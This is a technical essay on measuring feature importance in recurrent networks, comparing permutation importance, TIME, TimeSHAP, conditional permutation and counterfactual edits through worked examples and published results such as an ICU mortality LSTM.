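The scores of a channel's entries need not add up to the channel's own score. In the small recurrent network, the final state is h_3 = 2a_3 + a_2 + 0.5a_1 + b_3 + 0.5b_2 + 0.25b_1. Suppose h_3 forecasts the target exactly, and each entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing an entry with a donor's changes its value half the time, and each change shifts the forecast by the entry's weight w, so the average squared error rises by w²/2. The scores are therefore 2 for a_3, 0.5 for a_2 and 0.125 for a_1. If the three entries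 are independent, swapping all of channel a gives a score of 2.625, exactly the sum of the entries' scores.

Now suppose that the three entries of a always agree, as in a reading that stays constant during the recording. Swapping the whole channel shifts the forecast by 3.5 in half of the cases, so the channel's score is 6.125. The single-entry scores don't change, because swapping one entry leaves the other two at their original value. Their sum is now only 43% of the channel's score.

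Sood and Craven prove a general version for squared error, assuming that the channels are independent and that the model adds up separate contributions from the window and from the rest of the channel:

expected I(W) = 2·[cov(Y, g_W) − cov(g_W, g_rest)]

Here Y is the true outcome, g_W is the window's contribution to the prediction, and g_rest is the contribution of the rest of the channel. The second covariance subtracts the overlap between the window and the rest of the channel. For a_3 in the constant channel, the formula gives 2·(1.75 − 0.75) = 2.

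The gap between a channel's score and the sum of its single-entry scores grows with the length of the channel. If a model averages 48 identical hourly readings, the 48 single-entry scores add up to one forty-eighth of the channel's score. An analyst who ranks channels by adding up entry scores can therefore place a slowly changing channel, such as body temperature, below a fast-changing one that matters less as a whole.

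### Narrowing a channel down to a window

TIME, the method of Sood and Craven, therefore scores whole channels first and then looks for the part of each channel that matters. It needs only a trained model and a test set. For every important channel it assumes one important window, with an unimportant stretch before it and another after it. Each stretch should be as long as possible while its own score stays below

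((1 − γ)/2)·I(j, [1, L])

where L is now the length of the sequence and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. With γ = 0.9, swapping either stretch may cost at most 5% of what swapping the whole channel costs.

A binary search finds the two stretches. In a 48-hour record, it first swaps hours 1 to 24. If the score for that swap is too high, it tries a shorter stretch; otherwise, it tries a longer one. Finding each end takes about six tries, whereas scoring every possible window would take more than a thousand. The scores of separate stretches do not always add up to the score of the whole channel, so the window that remains may not account for the share γ of the channel's importance.

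Sood and Craven expect the search to keep important hours, because breaking the correlations between them and the rest of the window tends to inflate their score. The reverse happens with the averaging model. Swapping k of its 48 identical readings produces (k/48)² of the channel's score, which stays below 5% up to k = 10. With γ = 0.9, the search would cut ten hours from each end and report hours 11 to 38, although the model uses all 48 equally.

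TIME then tests whether the order of the values in the window matters by shuffling each patient's values among the time steps in that window. Shuffling changes the prediction of a model that responds to a rising trend, but not that of a model that averages the window.

### Telling a real effect from chance

Even a useless channel can raise the loss a little in a particular reshuffling. TIME therefore computes a p-value from the share of reshufflings that did not make the model worse:

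p = (number of reshufflings with average loss no higher than the original + 1) / (|P| + 1)

If none of 50 reshufflings matches the original loss, p is 1/51, or about 0.02. Reversing the comparison identifies overfitted features, whose removal improves the model's predictions.

With many channels, some will reach a low p-value by chance. TIME limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. It arranges the tests in a tree, with the whole channel at the top, then its window, then the order within the window. It runs a test only if the one above it was significant. Among tests at the same branching point, it applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.1·r/m. The tests with the r smallest p-values count as significant, which keeps the false discovery rate at 0.1.

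Testing channels instead of entries makes this correction much less severe. With 50 reshufflings, two out of ten channels at the lowest possible p-value are enough for both to count as significant, whereas 40 out of 200 entries must reach that p-value before any of them counts.

### A test with known answers

Sood and Craven compared TIME with other methods on 100 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 instances, ten channels and 20 time steps. In each dataset, five channels were relevant to the outcome, each through one randomly placed window. The models were formulas with 90% classification accuracy rather than trained networks, so the correct answer was known. Power is the share of relevant channels that a method found.

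| Method | Power | False discovery rate | Windows reported | Median runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 0.930 | 0.037 | 4.9 | 371 s |
| Permutation of single entries | 0.836 | 0.164 | 9.3 | 1,478 s |
| SAGE | 0.806 | 0.194 | 11.1 | 15,384 s |
| LIME, aggregated | 0.710 | 0.290 | 8.5 | 572 s |
| Replacement with zeros | 0.676 | 0.324 | 8.1 | 29 s |

SAGE is a global, loss-based version of Shapley values. The LIME scores combine explanations of individual predictions across the dataset. All methods except TIME treated the 200 entries as separate columns.

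The setup favours TIME in one respect, because each relevant channel had a single contiguous window, as TIME assumes. The other methods also had to select as many channels as were truly relevant, so each relevant channel they missed was replaced by an irrelevant one, and their power and false discovery rate add up to one. This requirement doesn't explain TIME's higher power, though. A variant of TIME that could select no more entries than were truly relevant had a power of 0.922, which is almost as high.

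Adding the false discovery correction to single-entry permutation lowered its power to 0.326, with a standard deviation of 0.451. A spread that wide suggests that the method tended to detect either almost all of the relevant entries or almost none. This would fit the threshold of 40 entries above if the method used the same 50 reshufflings.

### An LSTM that predicts deaths in intensive care

Sood and Craven also applied TIME to an LSTM that uses the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Its 76 input channels include some that only mark which values the researchers had filled in. The data came from the public MIMIC-III database, with 14,682 stays for training, 3,221 for the TIME analysis and 3,236 for testing. About 13% of the patients died.

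TIME found 31 of the 76 channels important. Their windows almost always covered the more recent hours, which makes sense because abnormal readings late in the stay are a stronger sign of danger. For some channels the order of the values also mattered, so the LSTM may use trends as well as levels.

Nobody knows the correct answer for a trained network, so Sood and Craven used an indirect check. They removed the other 45 channels, set the values outside the important windows to zero, and retrained the LSTM. They then measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher score than one who survived. In the preprint, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original. Twenty models retrained on 31 randomly chosen channels and windows averaged 0.801, with a standard deviation of 0.015. In the published version, which used a slightly different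 value of γ, the retrained model's AUC was 0.835.

| Inputs chosen by | AUC after retraining | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE with mean values | 0.840 | 101 |
| Permutation of single entries | 0.837 | 225 |
| TIME | 0.835 | 31 |
| Replacement with zeros | 0.818 | 61 |
| Random choice | 0.801 | 31 |
| LIME, aggregated | 0.784 | 38 |

All the methods selected the same number of channels and time steps. TIME's AUC was about as good as the best, and its list was much shorter. The inputs selected by aggregating LIME explanations did worse than the average random selection. This result from a recurrent network is rare direct evidence that combining explanations of single predictions can give a poor global ranking.

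The retraining test measures how much information the chosen inputs contain. Like any comparison with a retrained model, it can't show that the original LSTM relied on them. It also distinguishes only roughly between the methods, since a model retrained on randomly chosen inputs came within 0.04 of the full model.

TIME requires regularly sampled sequences of equal length that line up in time, which rules out most text and event data. It also allows only one window per channel, so if a model uses the first and last hours of a record but not the middle, TIME will return one long window that covers both.

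### Blanking out a signal

A simpler method is to replace a channel with a constant, which needs no donors. Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021) tested this on several recurrent networks in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*. One was a GRU that estimated blood pressure over ten seconds from an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a photoplethysmogram (PPG), which records the pulse optically at the fingertip. They replaced one signal at a time with zeros or its mean value in the dataset. The table shows how much the GRU's average absolute error rose.

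| Replacement | Data | Without ECG | Without PPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Validation | 2.52 | 2.42 |
| Mean | Validation | 2.07 | 3.15 |
| Zeros | Test | 1.33 | 2.38 |
| Mean | Test | 1.20 | 2.17 |

On the validation data, the ECG ranked first by a small margin when inputs were replaced with zeros, and the PPG ranked first by a larger margin when they were replaced with the mean. Resta and colleagues consider the type of replacement secondary, and it did not change the order on the test data. But for a second GRU, which predicted chest vibrations from ECG and breathing, the order of the inputs differed between the validation and test data. Without the ECG, its error rose by 0.37 on the validation data and 0.11 on the test data. Without breathing, it rose by 0.04 on the validation data and 0.24 on the test data.

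Blanking out shorter stretches of the first GRU's signals also changed their order of importance. The ECG had a larger average effect on the output than the PPG with stretches of 25 time steps (0.62 against 0.52), but a smaller one with 125 steps (1.43 against 1.54). These differences are smaller than or close to the reported spreads, so they are weak evidence for either order.

A constant is also an unusual input. A heart trace that stays at its mean for ten seconds does not resemble a living patient's recording, whereas a donor's trace is a real recording. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) calls the treatment of absent features in time-series explanations "largely heuristic".

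### Averaging explanations of single predictions

Another way to get a global score is to explain many predictions separately and combine the results. Bento and colleagues' TimeSHAP approximates Shapley values for whole channels, whole events or groups of entries. It replaces absent channels and events with averages from the training data.

The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional event, so TimeSHAP first merges the oldest events into one block if their joint contribution is small. In the bank fraud model, this cut the average sequence from 182 events to 33. Merging also made the scores more stable, but their standard deviation across ten runs was still 0.98 times their mean, down from 1.71 times.

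To measure importance globally, Bento and colleagues averaged the scores over all sequences that the model flagged as fraud, using the first flagged event in each. The average doesn't cover accounts that the model didn't flag, including any fraudulent ones. It can also hide features that matter only in some sequences. Events more than five steps back contributed almost nothing on average, yet in many sequences an event between five and 20 steps back contributed a lot.

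Averaged TimeSHAP scores measure effects on the model's output, not on its error. The client's age contributed 0.090 to the average score of a flagged sequence, about as much as the type of event (0.092). A high contribution may come from correctly or incorrectly flagged sequences.

For text, researchers combine scores by word. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, did this with Anchor, a method that marks a word in a text if the prediction usually survives random changes to the other words. If A⁺ is the number of times that Anchor marked a word and A⁻ the number of times it did not, two possible global scores are

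√A⁺ and A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻)

The first score favours common words. If Anchor marks "the" by mistake in 100 of 10,000 occurrences, "the" scores 10, while a word that appears once and is marked that one time scores 1. The second score reverses the order, giving "the" 0.01 and the rare word 1. On reviews of toys, the top ten words for one class included "it", "the" and "to" under the first score, and "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths" under the second.

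Mor and colleagues instead compare a word's share of all marked occurrences with its share of all unmarked ones. To check the top words, they appended short sentences containing one of them to texts of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, but replacing "small" with "usual" lowered it by only 8%. So combined local explanations can find words that affect predictions across a dataset. They tested a logistic regression and two transformers, BERT and DeBERTa, but no recurrent models. The standard version of Anchor took almost two days to process 10,000 texts, which Mor and colleagues reduced to minutes.

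For time series, *L2GTX* (2026) groups recurring temporal patterns into clusters and treats each cluster as a feature. A cluster's global importance is the square root of its summed absolute importance over all instances, so a pattern can rank highly because it occurs often.

### Sharing credit among redundant entries

Permuting whole windows avoids understating a redundant channel but gives no score for each hour. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, score single entries in a way that still accounts for redundancy. They calculate Shapley values from the error of a forecast instead of the forecast itself. If S is the set of entries that keep their values while all others take their training means, the value of S is

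v(S) = −(y − f(x_S))²

Suppose a model averages two readings that both equal 1, the true outcome is 1, and we replace any removed reading with its training mean of 0. The squared error is 0 with both readings, 0.25 with one and 1 with neither. Removing either reading alone raises the error by 0.25, so the two one-at-a-time scores add up to 0.5, half of the increase from removing both. To get Shapley values, we start with neither reading and restore them one by one. The first restored reading lowers the error by 0.75 and the second by 0.25. Averaging over both orders gives each reading a score of 0.5, so the two scores add up to the full increase of 1.

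An exact calculation for 24 hours and 14 channels would need 2^336 combinations. Zhao and colleagues instead sample random orders and use each one both forwards and backwards, as a pair. For a linear model with squared error, one pair gives the exact answer. For other models, they use 32 pairs to estimate how importance varies over time, which takes 21,568 model runs for each window of data.

The study compared Shapley rankings with rankings from one-at-a-time scores on an LSTM, a transformer and a linear forecaster, using climate, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data. It removed entries in order of importance and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. It reports that Shapley rankings did better across datasets and types of model. However, it removed entries by replacing them with the same mean values that the Shapley calculation used, which may help the Shapley rankings.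 Each ranking also came from only 24 windows of data.

TIME and TempShap need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could also be applied to state-space models, a newer family of sequence models that carry a state forward through mostly linear updates.

### Swaps that create impossible inputs

Like CoMTE's edits, a swap between patients keeps each channel realistic but can make the whole record impossible. A patient with a diastolic blood pressure of 100 might receive a systolic pressure of 95 from a donor, although systolic pressure is always higher than diastolic. This record is off-distribution, so the error on it is a poor guide to how the model uses blood pressure.

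*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) measured the effect on random forests and small feed-forward networks, using tabular data with ten features and a known linear relationship. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above three others with the same influence on the outcome, and often above a feature with 20% more influence. Linear models trained on the same data kept the correct order.

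Hooker and Mentch attribute this to extrapolation, since the swaps produced combinations of the two features that hardly occurred in the training data. A linear model extends the same straight line to those combinations, but the neural networks' predictions varied widely from one trained network to the next, and the random forests' predictions were systematically wrong. LSTMs are also flexible, and neighbouring channels in a patient's record are often strongly correlated, so we should expect similar inflation, though this experiment doesn't show how large it would be.

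Correlation can make permutation scores too low or too high. Swapping one entry of a channel understates the channel's importance because neighbouring entries repeat the information. Any swap that breaks up correlated values can also overstate their importance, because it gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

### Drawing replacement values that fit

Conditional permutation replaces a feature with a value that is plausible given the other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for tables. The method trains a model to predict the feature from all the others, then adds the residual from another row to the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a heart rate of 90 for a patient whose actual rate is 96, so the residual is +6. If the other patient's residual is −4, the first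 patient's new heart rate is 86.

This can still produce impossible values near the edge of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore convert each feature to a bell-curve scale by rank, swap the residuals on that scale, and convert back. This keeps every value within the range seen in the data. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly normal on that scale. Records with on-off flags and long time series are unlikely to meet this condition exactly.

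Conditional permutation also measures something else. Suppose the outcome is u + v, the model predicts it perfectly, and u and v both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For jointly normal features and squared error, the scores are:

| Change | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Swap u alone | 2.00 |
| Replace u with a plausible value given v | 0.38 |
| Remove u and retrain | 0.19 |
| Swap u and v together from the same donor | 7.60 |

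The model gives u the same weight in the first two rows, but conditional permutation measures only the information in u that v doesn't supply. If u and v were identical, u would score zero even though the model uses it. Ordinary permutation doesn't have this problem. Borgonovo and colleagues note that a closely related measure, the average squared change in the model's output after a free swap, is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature.

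*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) also objects that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of correlated features. It adds that the method can still require a lot of extrapolation when there are many other features to match, because too few real instances agree on all of them.

For a sequence, the analyst also has to choose which values the replacement is conditioned on. A single hour's heart rate is almost fully predictable from the hours before and after it, so its conditional score would be close to zero in nearly every record. Replacing a whole channel avoids this, but it requires a separate model for each channel, such as one that can generate a realistic 48-hour heart rate from the other channels. Sood and Craven considered conditional permutation for TIME but say that it is challenging to estimate the conditional distributions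 efficiently and accurately for temporal data.

Swapping correlated channels together takes less computation because it needs no extra model, and TIME already supports it. For example, systolic and diastolic pressure stay consistent with each other if they come from the same donor. But the pair then receives a single score, from which we can't tell which of the two pressures the model uses.

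## Why do local edits and dataset-wide perturbation rank features differently?

A counterfactual search looks for any change that flips a prediction, even one that appears in no sequence in the dataset. Permutation importance uses only differences that already exist between sequences. A model's prediction can therefore depend strongly on a channel whose permutation score is zero, as happens with the small recurrent network from the first section on a suitable dataset.

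### One network, two opposite rankings

Suppose a dataset holds eight sequences. Channel a is (0, 0, 1) in all of them, while channel b takes each of its eight possible forms once. The network's final state is then

h_3 = 2 + b_3 + 0.5b_2 + 0.25b_1

and it predicts class 1 if h_3 is at least 2.5. We take the network's own outputs as the true labels, so its accuracy starts at 100%.

| b_1, b_2, b_3 | h_3 | Class | Entries of a that flip it alone | Entries of b that flip it alone |
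|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0 | a_1, a_2 | b_2, b_3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.25 | 0 | a_1, a_2 | b_2, b_3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2.50 | 1 | a_3 | b_2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2.75 | 1 | a_3 | b_2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 1 | a_3 | b_3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3.25 | 1 | a_3 | b_3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3.50 | 1 | a_3 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.75 | 1 | a_3 | none |

To learn what keeps sequences in class 1, an analyst would edit the six sequences in that class. Changing one entry of a flips all six, and changing one entry of b flips four, so a ranks first.

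Permutation gives the opposite order. Every sequence has the same a, so swapping it between sequences changes nothing, and its score is zero. Swapping b changes the prediction for a class 1 sequence with two of its seven possible donors, and for a class 0 sequence with six of the seven. On average, 3/7 of the predictions change, and accuracy falls to 57%. *Interpretable intrusion detection for IoT* also swaps whole series to rank the inputs of a network with convolutional and bidirectional LSTM layers.

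Both rankings are correct. Channel a never varies across these eight sequences, so it explains none of the differences between their predictions, but its one active entry supplies 2 of the 2.5 that class 1 requires. If a were (0, 0, 0), h_3 could not exceed 1.75 and the network would predict class 0 whatever b was. The permutation score does not measure this dependence on a.

The disagreement comes from the dataset rather than the network. If the dataset instead holds all 64 possible inputs once, swapping *a* changes 46% of the predictions and swapping *b* changes 16%, so permutation also ranks *a* first. Rankings can also change when a hospital model is used on new patients. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* measures permutation importance for an LSTM tested on American and European patients. A channel that hardly varies in one group but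 varies widely in the other can rank differently in the two, even though the network's weights are the same.

### Two copies of one signal

Redundant channels can reverse a ranking even when every channel varies. Consider a recurrent network that remembers whether any of three channels has been on:

h_t = max(h_(t-1), u_t, v_t, w_t), with h_0 = 0

The model raises an alarm if its final state is 1. Channels u and v are copies of one signal, such as a monitor reading that the hospital system logs twice, and w is independent of them. Of 100 sequences, 30 contain only the copied signal, 20 contain only w, 20 contain both and 30 contain neither. The model raises an alarm for 70 of these sequences. Edits and swaps apply to whole channels, and donors come from all 100 sequences.

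To stop an alarm, an edit has to switch off every channel that is on. Each copy therefore appears in 50 of the 70 smallest edits, and w appears in 40.

Swapping u alone can't stop an alarm that u and v both support, because v is still on. It only creates false alarms in the 30 sequences without any signal, half of which receive an active u, so 15 predictions change. Swapping w affects the 50 sequences without the copied signal. On average, 12 of the 20 with w lose it and 12 of the 30 without it gain it, so 24 predictions change.

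| Score | u | v | w | u and v together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of smallest edits that change it | 71% | 71% | 57% | 71% |
| Predictions changed by swapping it | 15% | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| Alarms stopped by changing it alone | 0% | 0% | 29% | 43% |

Change frequency ranks the copies, u and v, first, while permutation ranks w first. Replacing u and v together with values from the same donor puts them back ahead of w, so redundancy explains the whole reversal.

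The last row is necessity, which is as local as change frequency but agrees with permutation here. Necessity and permutation both test one channel at a time, so removing one copy shows little effect while the other remains. Change frequency avoids this problem because the edit changes both copies and the measure counts each change in full. Redundancy may also partly explain why top-ranked features often could not flip a prediction alone in the tabular tests of Mothilal and colleagues.

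If the network needed both copies to be on, deleting either one would remove their signal. A search that always tried u first would then always return u and never v, even though the two are interchangeable.

### A rare flag that decides a few sequences

Permutation importance also depends on how common a feature is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sequences contain a flag r, such as a recorded drug allergy. The network predicts class 1 whenever r is present, and otherwise predicts class 1 only when a more common channel, c, is on. Channel c is off in the 10 flagged sequences and on in half of the other 990.

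In the ten flagged sequences, removing r flips every prediction and changing c flips none. But across the dataset, swapping r changes only about 15 predictions. Nearly all of the ten flagged sequences lose their flag, which changes their predictions, and about ten others gain it, which changes the prediction in only half of them. Swapping c changes 495 predictions. Permutation therefore gives c a score of 49.5% and r a score of 1.5%, even though r determines the prediction in every sequence where it appears.

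Counterfactuals for the whole dataset give r much more weight. Adding the flag flips the prediction for each of the 495 sequences in class 0, so changing r alone can flip 505 predictions, compared with 990 for c. The score of c is therefore about twice that of r, instead of 33 times. The sequences with added flags aren't off-distribution, because with r on and c off they look just like the ten flagged ones. Such sequences are rare, but an edit counts the same however rare its result is.

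An analyst can also rank features within part of the data. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) computes change frequency for single instances, for regions of similar instances and for the whole dataset. On two tabular tasks, accident severity and loan approval, its global rankings correlated with SHAP's, but its regional rankings revealed factors that the global ones missed. In the example above, a region made up of the flagged sequences would give r a change frequency of 100% and c a change frequency of zero.

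### How far an edit may reach

The limit on edit size also affects local rankings. In the table of eight sequences, channel a ranked above channel b, with six flips to four, because only one entry could change. If two entries can change, switching off both b_2 and b_3 also flips the last two sequences, and the channels tie at six flips each.

Limiting the size of a single change can reverse the ranking. Suppose a model's score is min(3u, 0.3) + v, with both features starting at zero. Raising a feature by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score if the feature is u and 0.1 if it is v. Raising it by 1 still adds 0.3 for u, but adds 1 for v. The squashing functions in recurrent networks level off in a similar way, so a channel can rank high for small changes and low for large ones. For large changes, the analyst also has to decide what value counts as "off". Mucsányi and colleagues point out that gradients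 need no such reference value, but gradients describe only infinitesimal changes.

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, tested how the neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs that an explanation draws on, affects feature rankings. They used a linear support vector machine on three tabular medical datasets, for heart disease (13 features), cervical cancer (24) and diabetes (7). They varied the neighbourhood's mix of classes and whether the altered inputs changed features at random or progressively, starting with one feature, then pairs, then larger sets. They did not vary the neighbourhood's radius, but the progressive version comes closest to a smaller neighbourhood because more of its samples share most of their values with the original input.

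For DiCE, they ranked features by how often each one changed in the 200 nearest counterfactuals. They then compared each ranking with the features' necessity using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset | DiCE, random changes | DiCE, progressive changes | SHAP, neighbours of the same class | SHAP, neighbours of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
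| Heart disease | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Cervical cancer | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The mix of classes strongly affected SHAP on two of the datasets. Progressive changes helped DiCE on all three, though its rankings still matched necessity only moderately. The sufficiency results are less reliable, because six of the seven SHAP values the paper lists for diabetes are identical to those for cervical cancer and do not fit the average beside them.

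In a linear model, each feature has the same weight for every input, so the choice of samples alone produced these differences. An LSTM's weighting varies between sequences, so the neighbourhood may matter even more for LSTMs, but Pawar and colleagues did not test one.

### A provable link between local edits and global dependence

The rankings can disagree, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves an exact relationship between the features that flip single predictions and the features a model needs overall. The proof covers models with binary inputs and two classes.

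Their definitions are stricter than the frequencies used so far. A set of features S is a local sufficient reason for an input x if fixing S at its values in x guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. S is a global sufficient reason if this is true for every possible input. A local contrastive reason for x is a set of features that can be changed to flip the prediction, so every valid edit changes such a set. A feature is locally necessary for x if it belongs to every local sufficient reason for x, which is equivalent to saying that changing it alone can flip the prediction.

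Every global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. Otherwise, a valid edit could flip the prediction by changing only features outside some global sufficient reason S. That is impossible, because the prediction must stay the same when the features in S keep their values.

The converse also holds. If a set H shares a feature with every contrastive reason of every input, no edit that leaves H unchanged can change a prediction, so H is a global sufficient reason. A complete list of local edits therefore determines which sets of features are sufficient for the whole model.

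Bassan and colleagues also prove that a model has only one irreducible global sufficient reason. If S and T are global sufficient reasons, and inputs x and z agree on every feature that S and T share, we can build a third input y that matches x on S and z on T. The model gives x and y the same prediction because S is sufficient, and it gives y and z the same prediction because T is. So x and z have the same prediction, which means the features shared by S and T are sufficient by themselves. Two different irreducible sets therefore can't both exist, because their shared features would form a smaller sufficient set.

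This unique set contains exactly the features that are locally necessary for at least one input. If changing feature i alone flips some prediction, {i} is a contrastive reason, and every global sufficient reason must contain i. If changing i alone never flips a prediction, the remaining features are sufficient, so i is not in the irreducible set.

In the small network, the set contains every one of the six entries except b_1. The other entries contribute multiples of 0.5 to h_3, so b_1 can raise it from 2 to 2.25 or from 2.5 to 2.75 but never moves it across the threshold of 2.5. Yet b_1 appeared in half of all valid edits in the earlier count, because switching it on or off doesn't affect whether an edit is valid. Changing one entry at a time avoids counting b_1 as important.

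### Why the proof does not give a ranking

The theorem covers all possible inputs, but an analyst has only a sample. In the six class 1 sequences in the table of eight, the only single changes that flip the prediction are to a_3, b_2 and b_3. One flip is enough to prove that a feature belongs to the set, so these three do. But together they are not sufficient to determine the class. When a_3 is on and b_2 and b_3 are off, switching on a_1 or a_2 changes the class, as the two class 0 sequences show. Failing to find a flip for a feature therefore doesn't prove that it is outside the set, unless the search covers every input.

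Bassan and colleagues also give an example that only makes sense as an incomplete list. They suppose that a model's contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and give {2, 4} as the smallest set that shares a feature with each. But {1, 4} and {2, 5} are the same size and also share a feature with each, which contradicts the uniqueness they prove. The contradiction arises because no binary model can have this as its complete list. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips a prediction, we can change them one after the other, and one of the two steps must cause the flip by itself. A complete list therefore always contains single features, but a sample of counterfactuals may contain none, and then several sets can fit it equally well.

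Even the complete set has no order, but we can rank the small network's input entries by the share of its 64 possible inputs at which changing that entry alone flips the prediction. The last column below shows permutation scores for single entries in the dataset of eight sequences.

| Entry | In the irreducible set | Flips the prediction alone, all 64 inputs | Predictions changed by swapping it, eight sequences |
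|---|---|---|---|
| a_3 | Yes | 75% | 0% |
| a_2 | Yes | 25% | 0% |
| b_3 | Yes | 25% | 29% |
| a_1 | Yes | 12.5% | 0% |
| b_2 | Yes | 12.5% | 29% |
| b_1 | No | 0% | 0% |

a_3 and a_1 are both in the set, unranked, although a_3 flips the prediction at six times as many inputs. In the dataset of eight, b_2 and b_3 have the same permutation score despite their different weights, because when a is held fixed, the network predicts class 1 whenever either b_2 or b_3 is on.

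The uniqueness proof also relies on every combination of values being a possible input, including combinations that never occur. For example, a model might compute u OR v on data where u and v are always equal. Over all four combinations, the irreducible set is {u, v}. Over the two that occur, either feature alone is enough, so {u} and {v} are both irreducible sets. The proof fails there because the input y would combine u from one sequence with v from another. Swapping one of two copied channels between sequences creates the same kind of impossible input.

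### The cost of finding the set

Bassan and colleagues worked out how hard these sets and features are to find for free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons and feed-forward ReLU networks. In the table, "easy" tasks take polynomial time. "Hard" tasks are either NP-complete, like finding the smallest edit that flips the prediction, or coNP-complete, which is similarly difficult. "Harder" tasks would probably stay difficult even with a tool that solved the hard ones instantly.

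| Task | Decision diagram: one input / all inputs | Perceptron: one input / all inputs | ReLU network: one input / all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | Easy / easy | Easy / hard | Hard / hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | Hard / easy | Easy / hard | Harder / hard |
| Check whether a feature is necessary | Easy / easy | Easy / easy | Easy / hard |
| Check whether a feature is redundant | Hard / easy | Hard / hard | Harder / hard |

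For a perceptron, the smallest sufficient set of features is harder to compute for the whole model than for one input. For ReLU networks and decision diagrams it is easier, because the global set is unique. A single input can have a number of irreducible sufficient sets that grows exponentially with the number of features, and finding the smallest requires choosing among them. To find the global set, we can start with all features and try to remove each one in turn. The order of removal doesn't change the result, whereas the order mattered when we undid the changes of a single edit.

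For a hospital record with 240 binary entries, this takes 240 checks. Each check must establish that no pair of inputs breaks sufficiency, which is a hard problem for a ReLU network and requires a verification tool.

Bassan and colleagues did not study recurrent networks, but their results on duality and uniqueness do not depend on how the model computes its output, so they hold for an LSTM that reads fixed-length binary sequences. Removing features one at a time also works for such a model, though the checks may be impractical.

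The paper also considers a graded measure, which is the share of all possible completions that preserve a prediction when some features are fixed. This share could be used to rank features, but counting the completions exactly is intractable even for a perceptron. The measure also weights every combination of values equally, so it may not reflect the data the model normally receives.

### Comparisons on the same recurrent network

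No published study appears to have ranked the inputs of the same recurrent network by both unrestricted counterfactuals and permutation importance. In the closest study, *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019), Hartl, Bachl and colleagues trained a three-layer LSTM to detect attacks in network traffic from 15 features of each packet. They looked for small edits that made the model classify attack traffic as harmless, but allowed only packet length and interarrival time (the time since the previous packet) to change. Such edits succeeded for most attack traffic.

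They then measured each feature's importance across the dataset by perturbing its values and, separately, by feature dropout, which withholds the feature from the network.

| Feature | Accuracy lost when perturbed | Accuracy lost under dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0.207 | 0.001 |
| Packet length (editable) | 0.165 | 0.001 |
| Destination port | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Interarrival time (editable) | 0.024 | 0 |

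Hartl and colleagues were astonished that the features changed in successful edits were "not even particularly important" to the classifier. That description fits interarrival time, which ranked tenth of 15 features when perturbed, but not packet length, which ranked second. The edits could change both features, so their success doesn't show that changing interarrival time alone can flip a prediction. The researchers also chose the two features in advance, so we don't know which ones an unrestricted search would have changed. Still, the results led them to separate a feature's importance from its sensitivity, meaning its potential to cause a wrong prediction.

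The protocol scores look like a real case of redundant features. The nine TCP flags among the inputs are all zero when a packet does not use TCP, so they carry much of the same information as the protocol field. A network without that field can use the flags and loses almost nothing. Perturbing the field while leaving the flags in place can produce contradictory packets, such as one with TCP flags and a different protocol, which may explain the much larger loss.

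Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, compared feature rankings from two counterfactual methods, DiCE and CEM, with those from SHAP and LIME. CEM looks for features whose absence keeps the prediction unchanged. The researchers trained a bidirectional LSTM for each of five online courses to predict whether students would pass, using 42 measures of behaviour per week. They explained the predictions for only 100 students per course because a counterfactual explanation took about 30 minutes per student.

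For one signal-processing course, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features. DiCE's scores were close to SHAP's, while CEM's differed from both. On two other courses, DiCE and CEM were about equally correlated with SHAP but less correlated with each other. The choice of method affected the scores more than the choice of course did. Two counterfactual methods can therefore disagree on a recurrent network as they do on tabular data, although some of the disagreement may come from how the scores were computed. CEM's scores multiplied the size of each change by the feature's standard deviation, whereas DiCE's came from a function in the DiCE library.

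All five methods explain single predictions, so the study provides no direct evidence about permutation importance. Even PermutationSHAP approximates Shapley values for one student at a time, rather than measuring how much the model's error rises when a feature is shuffled across a dataset.

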